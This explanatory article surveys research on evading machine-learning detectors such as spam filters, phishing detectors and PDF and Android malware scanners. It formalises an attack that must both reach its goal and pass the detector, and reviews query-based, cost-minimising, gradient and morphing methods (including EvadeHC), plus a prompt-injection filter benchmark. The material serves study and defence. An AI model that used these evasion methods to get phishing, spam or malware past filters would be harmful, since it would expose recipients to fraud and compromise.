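# Evading machine-learning detectors: how attacks that must both reach a goal and pass as harmless are defined and measured

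## What must an attacker achieve when a detector stands in the way?

In computer security, a detector is a learned model that sorts incoming material into harmless and malicious. Email providers run detectors on messages and attachments, antivirus companies on programs, and network operators on traffic. An algorithm learns the sorting rules from a large collection of examples that people have labelled. The detector then scores each new input for how suspicious it looks and rejects it if the score passes a threshold.

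People who send malicious material respond to detectors with evasion attacks, changing an input while the detector is in use so that the detector accepts it. The sender usually has a further goal. A phishing email, for example, poses as a message from a bank or an employer to extract a password or a payment, and it works only if the recipient believes it. The attacker therefore has to get the input past the detector and still have the intended effect on the person or computer that receives it.

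### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To score an email, a detector first needs software to extract numerical features from it, such as the number of links or the length of the text. The model computes its score from those numbers. Detectors now guard chatbots in the same way. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (text with embedded instructions meant to redirect a language model), assumes a filter that scores one string at a time and either blocks it or forwards it unchanged.

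Such a filter can mistakenly accept malicious inputs or reject harmless ones. Its true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it rejects. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 emails in a day, 100 of them phishing. With a high threshold, its detector rejects 80 of the phishing emails and 10 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is about 0.1%. The provider then lowers the threshold, and the detector rejects 95 phishing emails and 200 harmless ones. The true positive rate rises to 95%, but the false positive rate rises to about 2%, and roughly two thirds of the rejected emails are harmless.

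The two rates rise and fall together because harmless and malicious emails overlap in score. A real reminder to renew a password looks much like a fake one, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Engineers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and then pick a point on it. An email provider would lose customers if it blocked their invoices, so it is under pressure to pick a point where false positives are rare. This leaves a range of scores in which an attacker's malicious email gets through.

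In one older experiment, a stricter threshold left less room for evasion but did not prevent it. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, attacked Hidost, a detector of malicious PDF files, after lowering its threshold from 0 to −0.75, which made it accept fewer malicious files but reject more harmless ones. With the attack capped at 2,500 queries to the detector, their search method still found working malicious variants that Hidost accepted for as many as 62% of the files, against 8% for the method they compared it with.

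### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An attacker can interfere with a detector during training or after it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates the training stage, in which a model learns from data, from the deployment stage, in which it judges new inputs. Poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, for instance by getting spam into the mail from which a filter learns what harmless messages look like, so the finished model is flawed from the start. Evasion happens during deployment, as when a spammer rewords a message to get it past the filter.

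Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date evasion research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. (Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.) The spam studies showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could get it past a linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted features, without making it much harder to read. The attacker needed the message to stay readable because spam that nobody can read can't sell anything. The subject drew wide attention only from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a deep network misidentify the object in it.

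Claims about evasion also depend on what the attacker is assumed to know. A white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers make the assumption to test a detector against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or just the verdict.

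Dang and colleagues give a practical example of an attacker with minimal information. He wants to send a victim a PDF file containing malware but knows nothing about the scanner that the victim's email provider uses. He mails versions of the file to his own account at the same provider and notes which ones arrive. From each attempt, he learns only whether the file was accepted or rejected, and the provider will blacklist him after too many attempts.

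The term "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker knows what the system is for, and therefore roughly what data its builders trained it on, and must have some idea of which changes the detector could register. In their example, a malware detector watches programs run, so an attacker who only adds code that never executes changes nothing it measures and learns nothing from trying. Many studies therefore assume that the attacker has partial knowledge, which the NIST taxonomy calls gray-box. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows that the detector relies on discrete features of a website, and roughly which kinds of feature are hard to change, but who cannot see its parameters, training data or confidence scores.

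### One email, described twice

Because a detector extracts features, every input exists in two forms, and much confusion about evasion comes from failing to distinguish them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use "problem space" for the real objects, such as emails, PDF files and programs, and "feature space" for the numerical descriptions on which the model works. A feature mapping converts each object into its description.

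Suppose a phishing email has 120 words, two links to the same web domain and a request to confirm a password. The detector records only the word count, the number of links, the number of domains they lead to, and a 1 or 0 for whether the text mentions a password. In problem space, the email is the full message, including its greeting, pretext and tone, while in feature space it is the vector (120, 2, 1, 1).

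Editing the numbers is easy, but the result can be a list that no email could match. The list (120, 0, 1, 1) describes an email that has no links but whose links lead to one domain, which is impossible. The list (120, 2, 1, 0) is possible, but the attacker has to write a message that gets the reader to type in a password without ever mentioning one, and the rewriting will probably change the word count too. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. Turning the numbers back into an object is even harder for programs. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) identifies converting an altered feature list into a working executable file as the critical challenge for attacks of this kind.

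The most important gap here is that the description (120, 2, 1, 1) doesn't record whether a reader would believe the email. Many different emails share those four numbers, some persuasive and some ridiculous. An attack worked out only on the numbers can therefore show that the detector would accept a description, but not whether an email matching it would fool anyone.

### Two conditions on one input

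The attacker's task can now be put exactly. Let z be a real object, such as one particular email. Write G(z) = 1 if z does what the attacker wants, and G(z) = 0 if it does not; this is the goal condition. Write D(z) = accept if the detector classifies z as harmless, and D(z) = reject otherwise; this is the acceptance condition. The attack succeeds with z only if

G(z) = 1 and D(z) = accept.

The same input must meet both conditions, an outcome called joint success. In the undefended setting, where no detector stands between sender and target, only G has to hold.

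Researchers who study malicious files have long defined successful evasion by two requirements. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, require the altered file to receive the wrong label and keep its malicious function. Dang and colleagues use a tester that checks whether a file still behaves maliciously and a detector that accepts or rejects it. They count a file as evading only when the tester finds it malicious and the detector accepts it. They add that evasion would be impossible if the detector and tester were identical. The attacker therefore depends on the detector misclassifying some malicious files.

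*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who make a phishing email harder for automated systems to catch while keeping its deceptive appearance for the human recipient. What counts as G(z) = 1 depends on the scheme. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) found that 22.3% of the emails asked for something other than a click on a link, such as a phone call, a reply, opening an attachment or a cryptocurrency payment, either alone or alongside a link. G(z) also depends on the reader, since a message that deceives a new employee may not deceive the accountant. G therefore needs a stated test before anyone can measure it.

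An attacker might write many versions of a fake notice from a company's IT department that asks staff to log in on a copied page. Each version falls into one of four groups.

| | The filter accepts it: D(z) = accept | The filter rejects it: D(z) = reject |
|---|---|---|
| **It would deceive the reader: G(z) = 1** | Delivered and deceptive. The employee logs in on the copied page. This is joint success. | Deceptive but blocked. The employee would have believed it and never sees it. |
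| **It would not deceive the reader: G(z) = 0** | Delivered but unconvincing. The notice arrives, reads oddly, and the employee deletes it. | Neither. The notice is clumsy and the filter stops it too. |

Without a filter, both versions in the upper row succeed. The filter removes the upper right one, so its sender will start editing it to lower its score. Those edits can also spoil the message, which moves the email from the upper right to the lower left and gains the sender nothing. Dalmiere and colleagues found signs of this in 386 real phishing emails that users in France reported in 2024. In 111 of them the page code was malformed, probably to confuse automated analysis, and the researchers observed that badly broken code could also spoil the display for the victim. Malformed code was associated with higher spam scores in SpamAssassin, the filter they used, so in that configuration the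 trick may have raised the emails' scores as well as spoiling their display. This is a correlation in a small sample with one filter.

Dang and colleagues picture an attacker who starts with a malicious file that the detector rejects and keeps changing it at random. Eventually the file stops working as malware and the detector starts to accept it, but either can happen first. If the detector accepts the file before the malware breaks, the versions in between both work as malware and pass the detector. If the malware breaks first, no version on that path does both.

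Separate success rates for the two conditions therefore do not show how often an attack meets both. Suppose 60% of the versions of the IT notice pass the filter and 50% would deceive a reader. The share that does both could be as high as 50%, if every deceptive version passes, or as low as 10%, if every version the filter catches is deceptive. Some evaluations leave one condition out on purpose. *PIDS-Bench* counts an attack as successful as soon as the detector passes the text on, whether or not the language model behind it then does anything harmful, because the aim is to measure the filter by itself. This is sensible for comparing filters, but it counts the whole left-hand column of the table, so the figure is not an estimate of harm.

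### How the image-recognition definition differs

Most readers who know the term "adversarial example" will have met it in work on images, where it is defined differently. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. The attacker starts from an image x with the true label y and looks for a change δ that makes the model give x + δ a label other than y. The attack success rate is the share of test images that the model gets wrong while the size of δ, measured as a mathematical distance, stays within a limit ε. They warn that this rate is highly sensitive to the choice of ε.

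Here the wrong label is itself the goal, whereas the phisher needs it only to get past the detector. The distance limit takes the place of G. This is a reasonable shortcut for photographs, since a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if hardly any pixel has changed, so nobody needs to check. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* uses the same template for malware, describing an attacker who adds a change δ to a malicious sample and commonly keeps δ small to avoid suspicion or altered behaviour.

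For programs, the shortcut fails in both directions, as Tong and colleagues explain. An attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which creates a large distance but leaves the malware fully functional. Deleting a single JavaScript tag from a PDF file creates only a tiny distance, but it can stop the attack inside from working. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make the same complaint about pictures and video when the motive is security. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a system that recognises copyrighted footage. His viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a large added border as long as they can follow the fight, so he has no reason to keep his changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues still treat the labelling error as the attacker's success, but they allow for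 attacks in which the input must also carry some content or payload, such as malware that has to keep its function.

The NIST taxonomy reflects both traditions. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, without mentioning distance, while its main text adds that the sample is similar to the original. For cybersecurity, Vassilev and colleagues also require the example to respect the constraints of the application. They report a case in which real attackers did not try to keep the distance small. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing a minimal change. Such edits can alter many pixels and still leave a page that a hurried visitor takes for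 the real one.

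## How is the double requirement written as a formula?

Joint success is the test of whether a particular input has worked, but an attacker must also decide which of thousands of possible edits to make, how much of the original message to give up to get it delivered, and when to leave the message alone. Since 2004, researchers have modelled these decisions with four main kinds of formula. The acceptance condition looks much the same in all four, but the goal condition appears in a different place in each.

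An invented email makes them easier to compare. A spammer sells watches through a short message that ends with a link to his shop. The filter computes a score f(x) from the email's feature vector x and rejects the email if the score is 0 or higher. His original email, x₀, scores 3. Each ordinary office word he adds, such as "agenda" or "minutes", lowers the score by 1. Deleting the link lowers it by 5, but then nobody can order a watch.

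### Weighing the gain against the cost

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who both have something to gain and lose. The adversary changes x₀ into x and pays W(x₀, x), the sum of the costs of changing each feature. In return he receives a utility U_A that depends on the filter's verdict. It is U_A(−, +) if the filter labels his malicious email harmless and a smaller amount, U_A(+, +), if the filter catches it. (The first sign is the filter's label and the second is the truth.) His payoff from one email is therefore

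U_A(label of x, +) − W(x₀, x),

and he looks for the changes that make this as large as possible on average. Write ΔU_A for the difference U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +), which is what acceptance is worth to him. His best strategy is then to find the cheapest version that the filter accepts and send it if it costs less than ΔU_A. Otherwise he sends x₀ unchanged. The cost of that cheapest accepted version is the minimal evasion cost.

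Suppose the watch seller gains 10 from delivery, loses 1 for each added word, and loses 30 if the link is removed. Adding four words lowers the score to −1 and leaves him a net gain of 6, so he adds them. If he gained only 3 from delivery, he would not add them, because he would lose 4 by doing so.

The formula has no separate term for G. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not alter his emails so much that they no longer help sell his product, but this follows from the formula only if W assigns a large enough penalty to the damaging changes. If the penalty for the link were 1, as for any other item, the accepted email with the lowest total penalty would be the one without the link. Adding up separate penalties also has a limitation. If the email had two links to the shop, the seller could lose either one without harm but not both, and two small penalties cannot add up to the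 large one needed for losing both.

Finding the changes with the lowest total cost is computationally hard, even for an attacker who knows everything about the filter. The filter in this study is naive Bayes, which takes the ratio of each word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The spammer must lower that total enough for the message to pass as legitimate, at the least cost. This is a form of the knapsack problem, where one chooses what to pack from items of different value and weight, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to whole numbers so that they can build the answer up from smaller cases.

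They tested the strategy on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word added. With the lightest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, the filter missed 408. A filter designed to anticipate the added words missed only 93, but it was given the exact number of units the spammer lost for each word.

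These are counts of delivered messages. The word-adding attack depends on the original text still persuading readers after up to 20 words are added, which is plausible. The synonym attack depends on dictionary synonyms persuading readers as well as the words they replace, which is less safe to assume because many synonyms read oddly in context. Dalvi and colleagues measured the filter's errors but not readers' responses, so we don't know how many of the 481 were joint successes.

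Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, write the attacker's choice a little differently. Their attacker minimises

min{0, f(x)} + c(x, x₀),

where c(x, x₀) is the cost of turning x₀ into x and is zero if he changes nothing. As long as the filter rejects the email, f(x) is 0 or more and the first term is 0. If the watch seller adds two words, his score falls from 3 to 1, the filter still rejects the email, and he has paid for two words and gained nothing. Once the score drops below 0, the first term turns negative and each further drop counts in his favour. In the earlier model acceptance was a fixed prize, whereas this attacker keeps making changes until a lower score is no longer worth what it costs.

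The switch at 0 makes the expression awkward to minimise. Li and colleagues therefore minimise f(x) + c(x, x₀) and then check whether the filter accepts the result. If it doesn't, the attacker goes back to x₀. For a linear filter with continuous features, this procedure gives the best evasion, or the unchanged email if no evasion is better than that. The check is necessary because lowering an email's score can reduce f(x) + c(x, x₀) even when the filter still blocks the email.

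The formulas assume an attacker who finds the best available change, and real people may not. Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which participants tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The participants were markedly less successful than the optimised attacks, and the researchers concluded that such attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. Ten emails are weak evidence for so general a conclusion, but the comparison illustrates how real attackers can fall short of the worst case that the formulas describe.

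### Finding the cheapest accepted message by trial and error

An attacker who doesn't know the filter's parameters can still send test messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, ask how well he can do that way. They give him one message that the filter rejects and one that it accepts, and let him submit any others he likes and see the verdicts. He also has a cost function a(x), which is lowest for the email he would most like to send. His target is the minimal adversarial cost,

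MAC = the smallest a(x) among all x that the filter accepts.

For most of their results they use a linear cost,

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

Here xᵃ is the ideal email, xᵢ and xᵢᵃ are the values of feature i in the email the spammer sends and in the ideal one, and aᵢ is the weight given to each unit of change in that feature. In their example, xᵃ is the email that makes the best sales pitch for the spammer's product. Every change weakens the pitch, and they expect that removing the product's name would weaken it more than removing most other words.

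Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, take the ideal email to be the one the attacker would send if no filter marked it as malicious. The cost then measures how far the attacker has to depart from that email because of the filter.

The formula represents the attacker's purpose only through xᵃ and the costs. Lowd and Meek point out that in the extreme case where every email has the same cost, every accepted message is optimal. The attacker already has one accepted message, so he has solved his problem without a single query, even though that message may be someone's holiday greeting and unrelated to his purpose.

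Their main definition limits the number of queries. A class of detectors is *ACRE learnable* (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") under a class of cost functions if some algorithm always finds an accepted input of minimal cost with polynomially many queries. The number of queries must grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the detector and the two starting messages. If the algorithm guarantees only an accepted input costing at most k times the minimum, the class is *ACRE k-learnable*. The watch seller's minimum is 4, so an algorithm with k = 2 could leave him with a version that costs 8.

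For some detectors, an attacker has no efficient way to find the best message that gets through. If a filter accepts exactly two messages, an attacker who has the one that serves their purpose worse can find the better one only by luck or by trying nearly every possible message. Lowd and Meek prove two positive results for linear detectors.

If the features are continuous, an attacker with linear costs can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any small ε he chooses. He estimates each feature's weight by changing one feature at a time until the detector's verdict changes. Then he changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature would lower the score by less for the same cost.

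Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder because the attacker can change each one only once. Determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Even so, he can get within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost if all changes cost the same. He starts from the accepted message and undoes every difference from his ideal email that he can undo without rejection. He also replaces two existing changes with one new one wherever the message would still be accepted, and stops when neither step is possible. This guarantees the factor of 2 because, if an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful ones in his current version, so he could still swap it for those two.

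Lowd and Meek tested this search on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half the time it found a version within 17% of the minimal cost, and in the worst case the cost was 50% above the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never found a feature to start from, which were 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use. An email provider would almost certainly notice that many queries from one account, so an attack that needs only polynomially many queries is not necessarily practical. Lowd and Meek say they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse and that an attacker who knew the field could manage with far fewer queries.

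In the experiment, the researchers also assigned a cost of one to each word added or disguised. Disguising the product's name therefore cost the same as disguising any other word, although they had explained why it should cost more. The factor-of-2 guarantee has the same weakness because they proved it only for uniform costs, which are the least informative about what the attacker needs to keep.

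Li and Vorobeychik report that Nelson and colleagues later extended the query results with approximation algorithms for detectors that divide the feature space so that one side is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Li and Vorobeychik also object to costs based on plain distance. If the watch seller replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive", a filter with one feature per word registers two changes, a deletion and an addition, though the sales pitch is almost the same. Plain distance assigns this the same cost as deleting one useful word and adding an irrelevant one. Their own cost function allows for such substitutes.

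### Lowering the score within a limit

Lowd and Meek's attacker fixes the verdict and minimises the cost. One can also fix a limit on the changes and minimise the score. This is the approach of Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013. In its basic form, their attacker solves

minimise f(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

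where d(x, x₀) is the distance between the changed input and the original and d_max is the largest distance allowed. He doesn't stop as soon as the score passes below 0, since the defender could catch a borderline input by moving the threshold slightly. He pushes the score as low as the limit permits. If he cannot see the real detector's score, he trains a substitute detector and uses its score as an estimate.

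The formula now represents the attacker's goal through the limit, d_max. Biggio and colleagues justify this limit with the example of a spammer who can change only so many words before his message loses its meaning. The formula thus assumes that every input within the limit still does what the attacker wants, so researchers can use it in an evaluation without running or reading the inputs to check.

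At each step, the attack changes the features in the direction in which the score falls fastest, a method called gradient descent. This can lead to combinations of features unlike anything in the training data, where the score means little and a substitute detector may disagree with the real one. To keep the search on familiar ground, Biggio and colleagues subtract a second term and minimise

f(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

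subject to the same limit. The xᵢ are n inputs that the attacker knows the detector accepts as harmless. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and fades as they move apart, h sets how quickly it fades, and λ sets how much the whole term counts. The larger λ is, the more strongly the formula pulls x towards known harmless inputs. The researchers call this mimicry.

Both terms of this weighted sum help the attack pass as harmless. Mimicry does nothing to protect the goal and may work against it, as a demonstration with handwritten digits suggests. The attack altered an image of a 3 until a detector classified it as a 7. Without mimicry, the final image only weakly resembled a 7. With λ = 10, it looked like a mixture of the two digits. A phishing email altered to resemble the company newsletter might well read like a mixture of both, and it is far from obvious that it would still get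 anyone to log in.

Biggio and colleagues ran their main experiment on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, using detectors that count how often certain keywords occur in a file's structure. In addition to the distance limit, they required every count to stay the same or rise, because removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF file, while adding one is easy. The limit d_max was then the number of keywords the attacker could add. With the threshold set to reject 0.5% of harmless files, the linear detector missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker who trained a substitute detector on only 100 files did almost as well.

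Mimicry made evasion of the linear detector less successful, because the attacker used some of his additions to make files resemble ordinary ones. But it was essential against neural networks. Their scores hardly changed far from the threshold, so the plain attack had no slope to follow for many files. The neural networks had looked much more robust until the attack included mimicry, which suggests that a detector can appear strong because the attack used to test it is weak.

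The experiment measured the share of malicious files that the detectors missed. It relied on the rule against deletions to ensure that the altered files still ran their malicious code. The rule is sensible for this file format, but the evasion rates are joint success rates only if every altered file still ran its malicious code.

Li and colleagues also describe a version of their own model that is close to this one. It caps the total cost of changes instead of weighing that cost against the attacker's gain. The cap rules out a large change even when delivering the message is worth enough to a spammer to justify the change under the other version.

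### Testing the goal and the verdict separately

Dang and colleagues test the goal separately, using a tester T that checks whether a file is still malicious. Their attacker also has the detector D and a morpher M, but cannot look inside any of the three. M takes a file and a random number and returns a slightly altered file, always the same one for the same pair. Starting from x₀, the attacker applies M repeatedly to produce a path of files x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A file on the path achieves joint success, as measured by T, if T classifies it as malicious and D accepts it.

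Two numbers describe a path. Let m be the first step at which the file is no longer malicious and r the first step at which the detector accepts it. The gap is

gap = r − m.

The researchers illustrate this with two paths. On path A the file loses its malicious function at step 4 and gains acceptance at step 6. On path B it gains acceptance at step 3 and loses its function at step 5.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
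|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Path A:** still malicious? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| **Path A:** accepted? | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| **Path B:** still malicious? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Path B:** accepted? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Path A has a gap of 6 − 4 = +2. The file becomes harmless two steps before the detector accepts it, so no file on the path succeeds. Path B has a gap of 3 − 5 = −2, and the files at steps 3 and 4 both succeed. A gap of zero is also a failure, because the file becomes harmless at the same step that the detector first accepts it.

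This reading assumes that a file that has stopped being malicious stays harmless, and that a file the detector has stopped rejecting stays accepted. Dang and colleagues argue that random edits are unlikely to repair malicious code, because it takes careful construction, and just as unlikely to recreate the features that led the detector to reject the file. If the file on path A did become malicious again at step 7, it would succeed despite the gap of +2. The assumption also means that each property changes only once along the path, so the attacker can find each change by testing the middle file, discarding half the path and repeating, instead of testing every file.

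EvadeHC also uses the gap to guide its search. In each round, it generates 20 random paths and keeps the five with the most favourable gaps. It then starts new paths three quarters of the way to the step where each file breaks. The search needs guidance because on an average path the file breaks before the detector accepts it. For one malware file tested against the detector Hidost, the file stopped working after about 42 steps and was accepted after about 60, a gap of +18. Among 200 variants of that file, those that stayed malicious longer also tended to stay rejected longer, but the correlation was only 0.34. This weak correlation leaves room for unusual paths on which acceptance comes first.

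In the experiment, EvadeHC found a successful version of each of the 500 malicious PDF files against both Hidost and a second detector, PDFRATE. This 100% success rate is limited evidence of the attack's strength, because plain random search also reached it with unlimited queries, and the researchers had chosen files that the morpher could handle and that both detectors initially rejected. EvadeHC was much faster, however, taking five minutes per file on average against Hidost, compared with 6.7 hours for the simplest random search.

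In the test at Hidost's stricter threshold, which capped the number of queries, EvadeHC succeeded with 62% of the files, an earlier method by Xu and colleagues with 50%, and the baseline, an improved random search, with 8%. EvadeHC outperformed the earlier method even though it received only the detector's verdict, while the earlier method received the exact score. Dang and colleagues suspect that EvadeHC did better because it also used the tester's answers to choose where to search next, while the other method relied mainly on the detector's score. If they are right, keeping track of the goal helps attackers find evasions as well as helping researchers count them. The figures date from 2017 and cover two PDF detectors of that period, so they are weak evidence about current products.

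T is only a stand-in for G. In this experiment, T was a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that opened each file and watched for particular network requests and system calls. The success rates are therefore only as reliable as that test.

### Where the formulas part company

| Formulation | What the attacker tries to do | Where the goal is | How the formula can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility: Dalvi and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Get the most from acceptance after paying for changes | In the price of each change | A damaging change is too cheap |
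| Minimum cost: Lowd and Meek | Find the cheapest accepted input | In the ideal input and the price of departing from it | Vital and trivial features cost the same |
| Bounded change: Biggio and colleagues | Get the lowest score within a limit | In the limit and the kinds of change allowed | A damaging change fits within the limit |
| Separate tests: Dang and colleagues | Find an input that passes both tests with few queries | In a tester that examines candidate inputs | The tester overlooks the damage |

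The last two rows differ most, because a separate test checks whether the changed input still serves the attacker's goal, while a bounded-change formula assumes that it does if the change is small. The two can give opposite results for the watch seller's email. Let d count the items he adds or deletes, and let d_max be 1. Adding one office word leaves the score at 2, and deleting the link lowers it to −2, so the email without the link is the minimum. This email is within the limit and the filter accepts it, so it counts as a successful evasion under the bounded-change formula. It fails a separate test of whether a reader can still reach the shop.

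The formula also fails to select the version that would have worked. Adding four words gives a score of −1 and keeps the link, so that email passes both tests, but it lies outside the limit. Raising d_max to 4 allows this email, but the formula still selects a different one, because deleting the link and adding three words gives a lower score of −5. An evaluation based on the formula alone would report success at both limits, even though the spammer would not sell a watch in either case.

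Banning deletions, as Biggio and colleagues did for PDF files, would solve this problem. With d_max at 4 and only additions allowed, the attacker's best choice is to add the four office words. But the ban doesn't always preserve the attack's purpose. An extra comment hidden in a PDF file's structure is unlikely to stop the code inside from running, but adding a sentence to an email saying that the shop has closed would end the sales, even though every original word remains.

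A separate tester would catch that sentence if it checked for the right thing, but testing can be slow. Each sandbox run in Dang and colleagues' experiment took about 45 seconds, and a test with human readers would take far longer. Their tester also gives only a yes-or-no result. Four stray office words might put off half the watch seller's customers and leave the other half willing to buy, and a numerical penalty describes that partial loss better.

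## How can one check that the attacker's goal survives the changes?

A separate tester should look for different things depending on the attack. The watch seller's email has to lead readers to his shop, but nobody needs to mistake it for the earlier version. Other attackers have to preserve more of the original.

### What the attacker has to keep

Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by how freely the attacker can choose the input. The table lists their five cases from least freedom to most. In a "perturbation", the attacker alters an object he did not choose, while in the other cases he may build an input from scratch.

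| Case | What the attacker must supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An altered object that a person cannot tell from the original | A photograph with invisible changes to its pixels |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An altered object with the same content | An illegal stream of one particular boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for genuine | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
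| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or payload | A spam email, or a working piece of malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever a thief holds up to the face-recognition lock of a stolen phone |

Spam is content-constrained because spammers don't care which message gets through, as long as it delivers their advertisement. If the filter blocks one email, they can write another. Some put the advertisement in a picture and design the whole picture to get past the filter, so there is no original for it to resemble. Malware authors similarly control the entire program and need only a version that works. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that such an author would start from a random malicious file in a researcher's collection, or try to change as few of the detector's features as possible. A test of success for either attack should therefore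 examine the payload and ignore any resemblance to an earlier version.

Phishing combines two of the cases, so one has to check both that the email's payload, such as a link to a copied login page, still works and that the email still looks genuine.

The people who see an input can also want the attack to succeed or to fail. Viewers of the illegal boxing stream want the attacker to succeed, so a visible flaw does the streamer little harm. The guards want to keep the disguised visitor out, and a visible flaw can reveal the disguise to them.

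Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and by 2018 they had found no compelling case. In many of their examples, a less noticeable change would help the attacker, perhaps by delaying discovery, but if an invisible change failed, the attacker could still try a visible one. Researchers often cite a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it but a person doesn't. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could make cars miss the sign with far less effort, and no knowledge of machine learning, by putting a bag over it or knocking it over.

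This argument rests on examples, so someone could still find a convincing case. Until then, anyone who uses a small distance as the test of a successful attack has to justify that choice. Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but in most photographs it changes so many pixel values that the mathematical distance is large.

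### Four constraints on a real object

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four kinds of constraint that researchers should state before they attack real objects.

The *available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. For example, he might be able to add code to a program but not remove any. *Preserved semantics* covers what the object must still do or mean after the changes. *Plausibility* requires that a person who inspects the object would think it is genuine. *Robustness to preprocessing* requires that the changes survive any automatic cleaning before the detector scores the object. For example, adding invisible text to a spam email won't lower its score if the provider's software removes that text first.

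Let φ be the feature mapping and T a sequence of changes to the object z. In simplified notation, the attacker's problem is to

minimise f(φ(T(z))) over all available T,

subject to three conditions:

- every semantic test τ gives the same result for T(z) as for z;
- every plausibility check π gives π(T(z)) = 1;
- every cleaning step A leaves the object as it is, so A(T(z)) = T(z).

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics through tests. Two programs are therefore equivalent only according to a particular set of tests. If the only test is whether a file opens, any two files that open count as equivalent.

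Researchers in different fields have used very different methods to establish that the attacker's goal survives. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack on PDF detectors in which researchers ran each altered file in a sandbox to see whether its malicious network activity remained. Another group attacked text classifiers by replacing words with similar ones, and assumed that the sentence kept its meaning. A third group appended bytes to the end of Windows malware, where they do not affect the malicious code. The last two groups relied on preservation "by construction", meaning that they inferred from the kind of change they made that the goal would survive. Such an inference can be sound, but it fails if the change has an unforeseen effect.

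In *DroidBreaker*, a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) dispute two of the four constraints. They agree that the changes must be feasible and must preserve what the app does, but argue that malware may only need to get past the detector, not look normal to an analyst. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found no case that needs imperceptible changes. That finding is weaker support than they suggest, because an input can look genuine without resembling any particular original, and Gilmer and colleagues do describe attackers who have to look genuine. Scano and colleagues' stronger objection is that Pierazzi and colleagues claimed their own modified apps were plausible without asking anyone to judge them.

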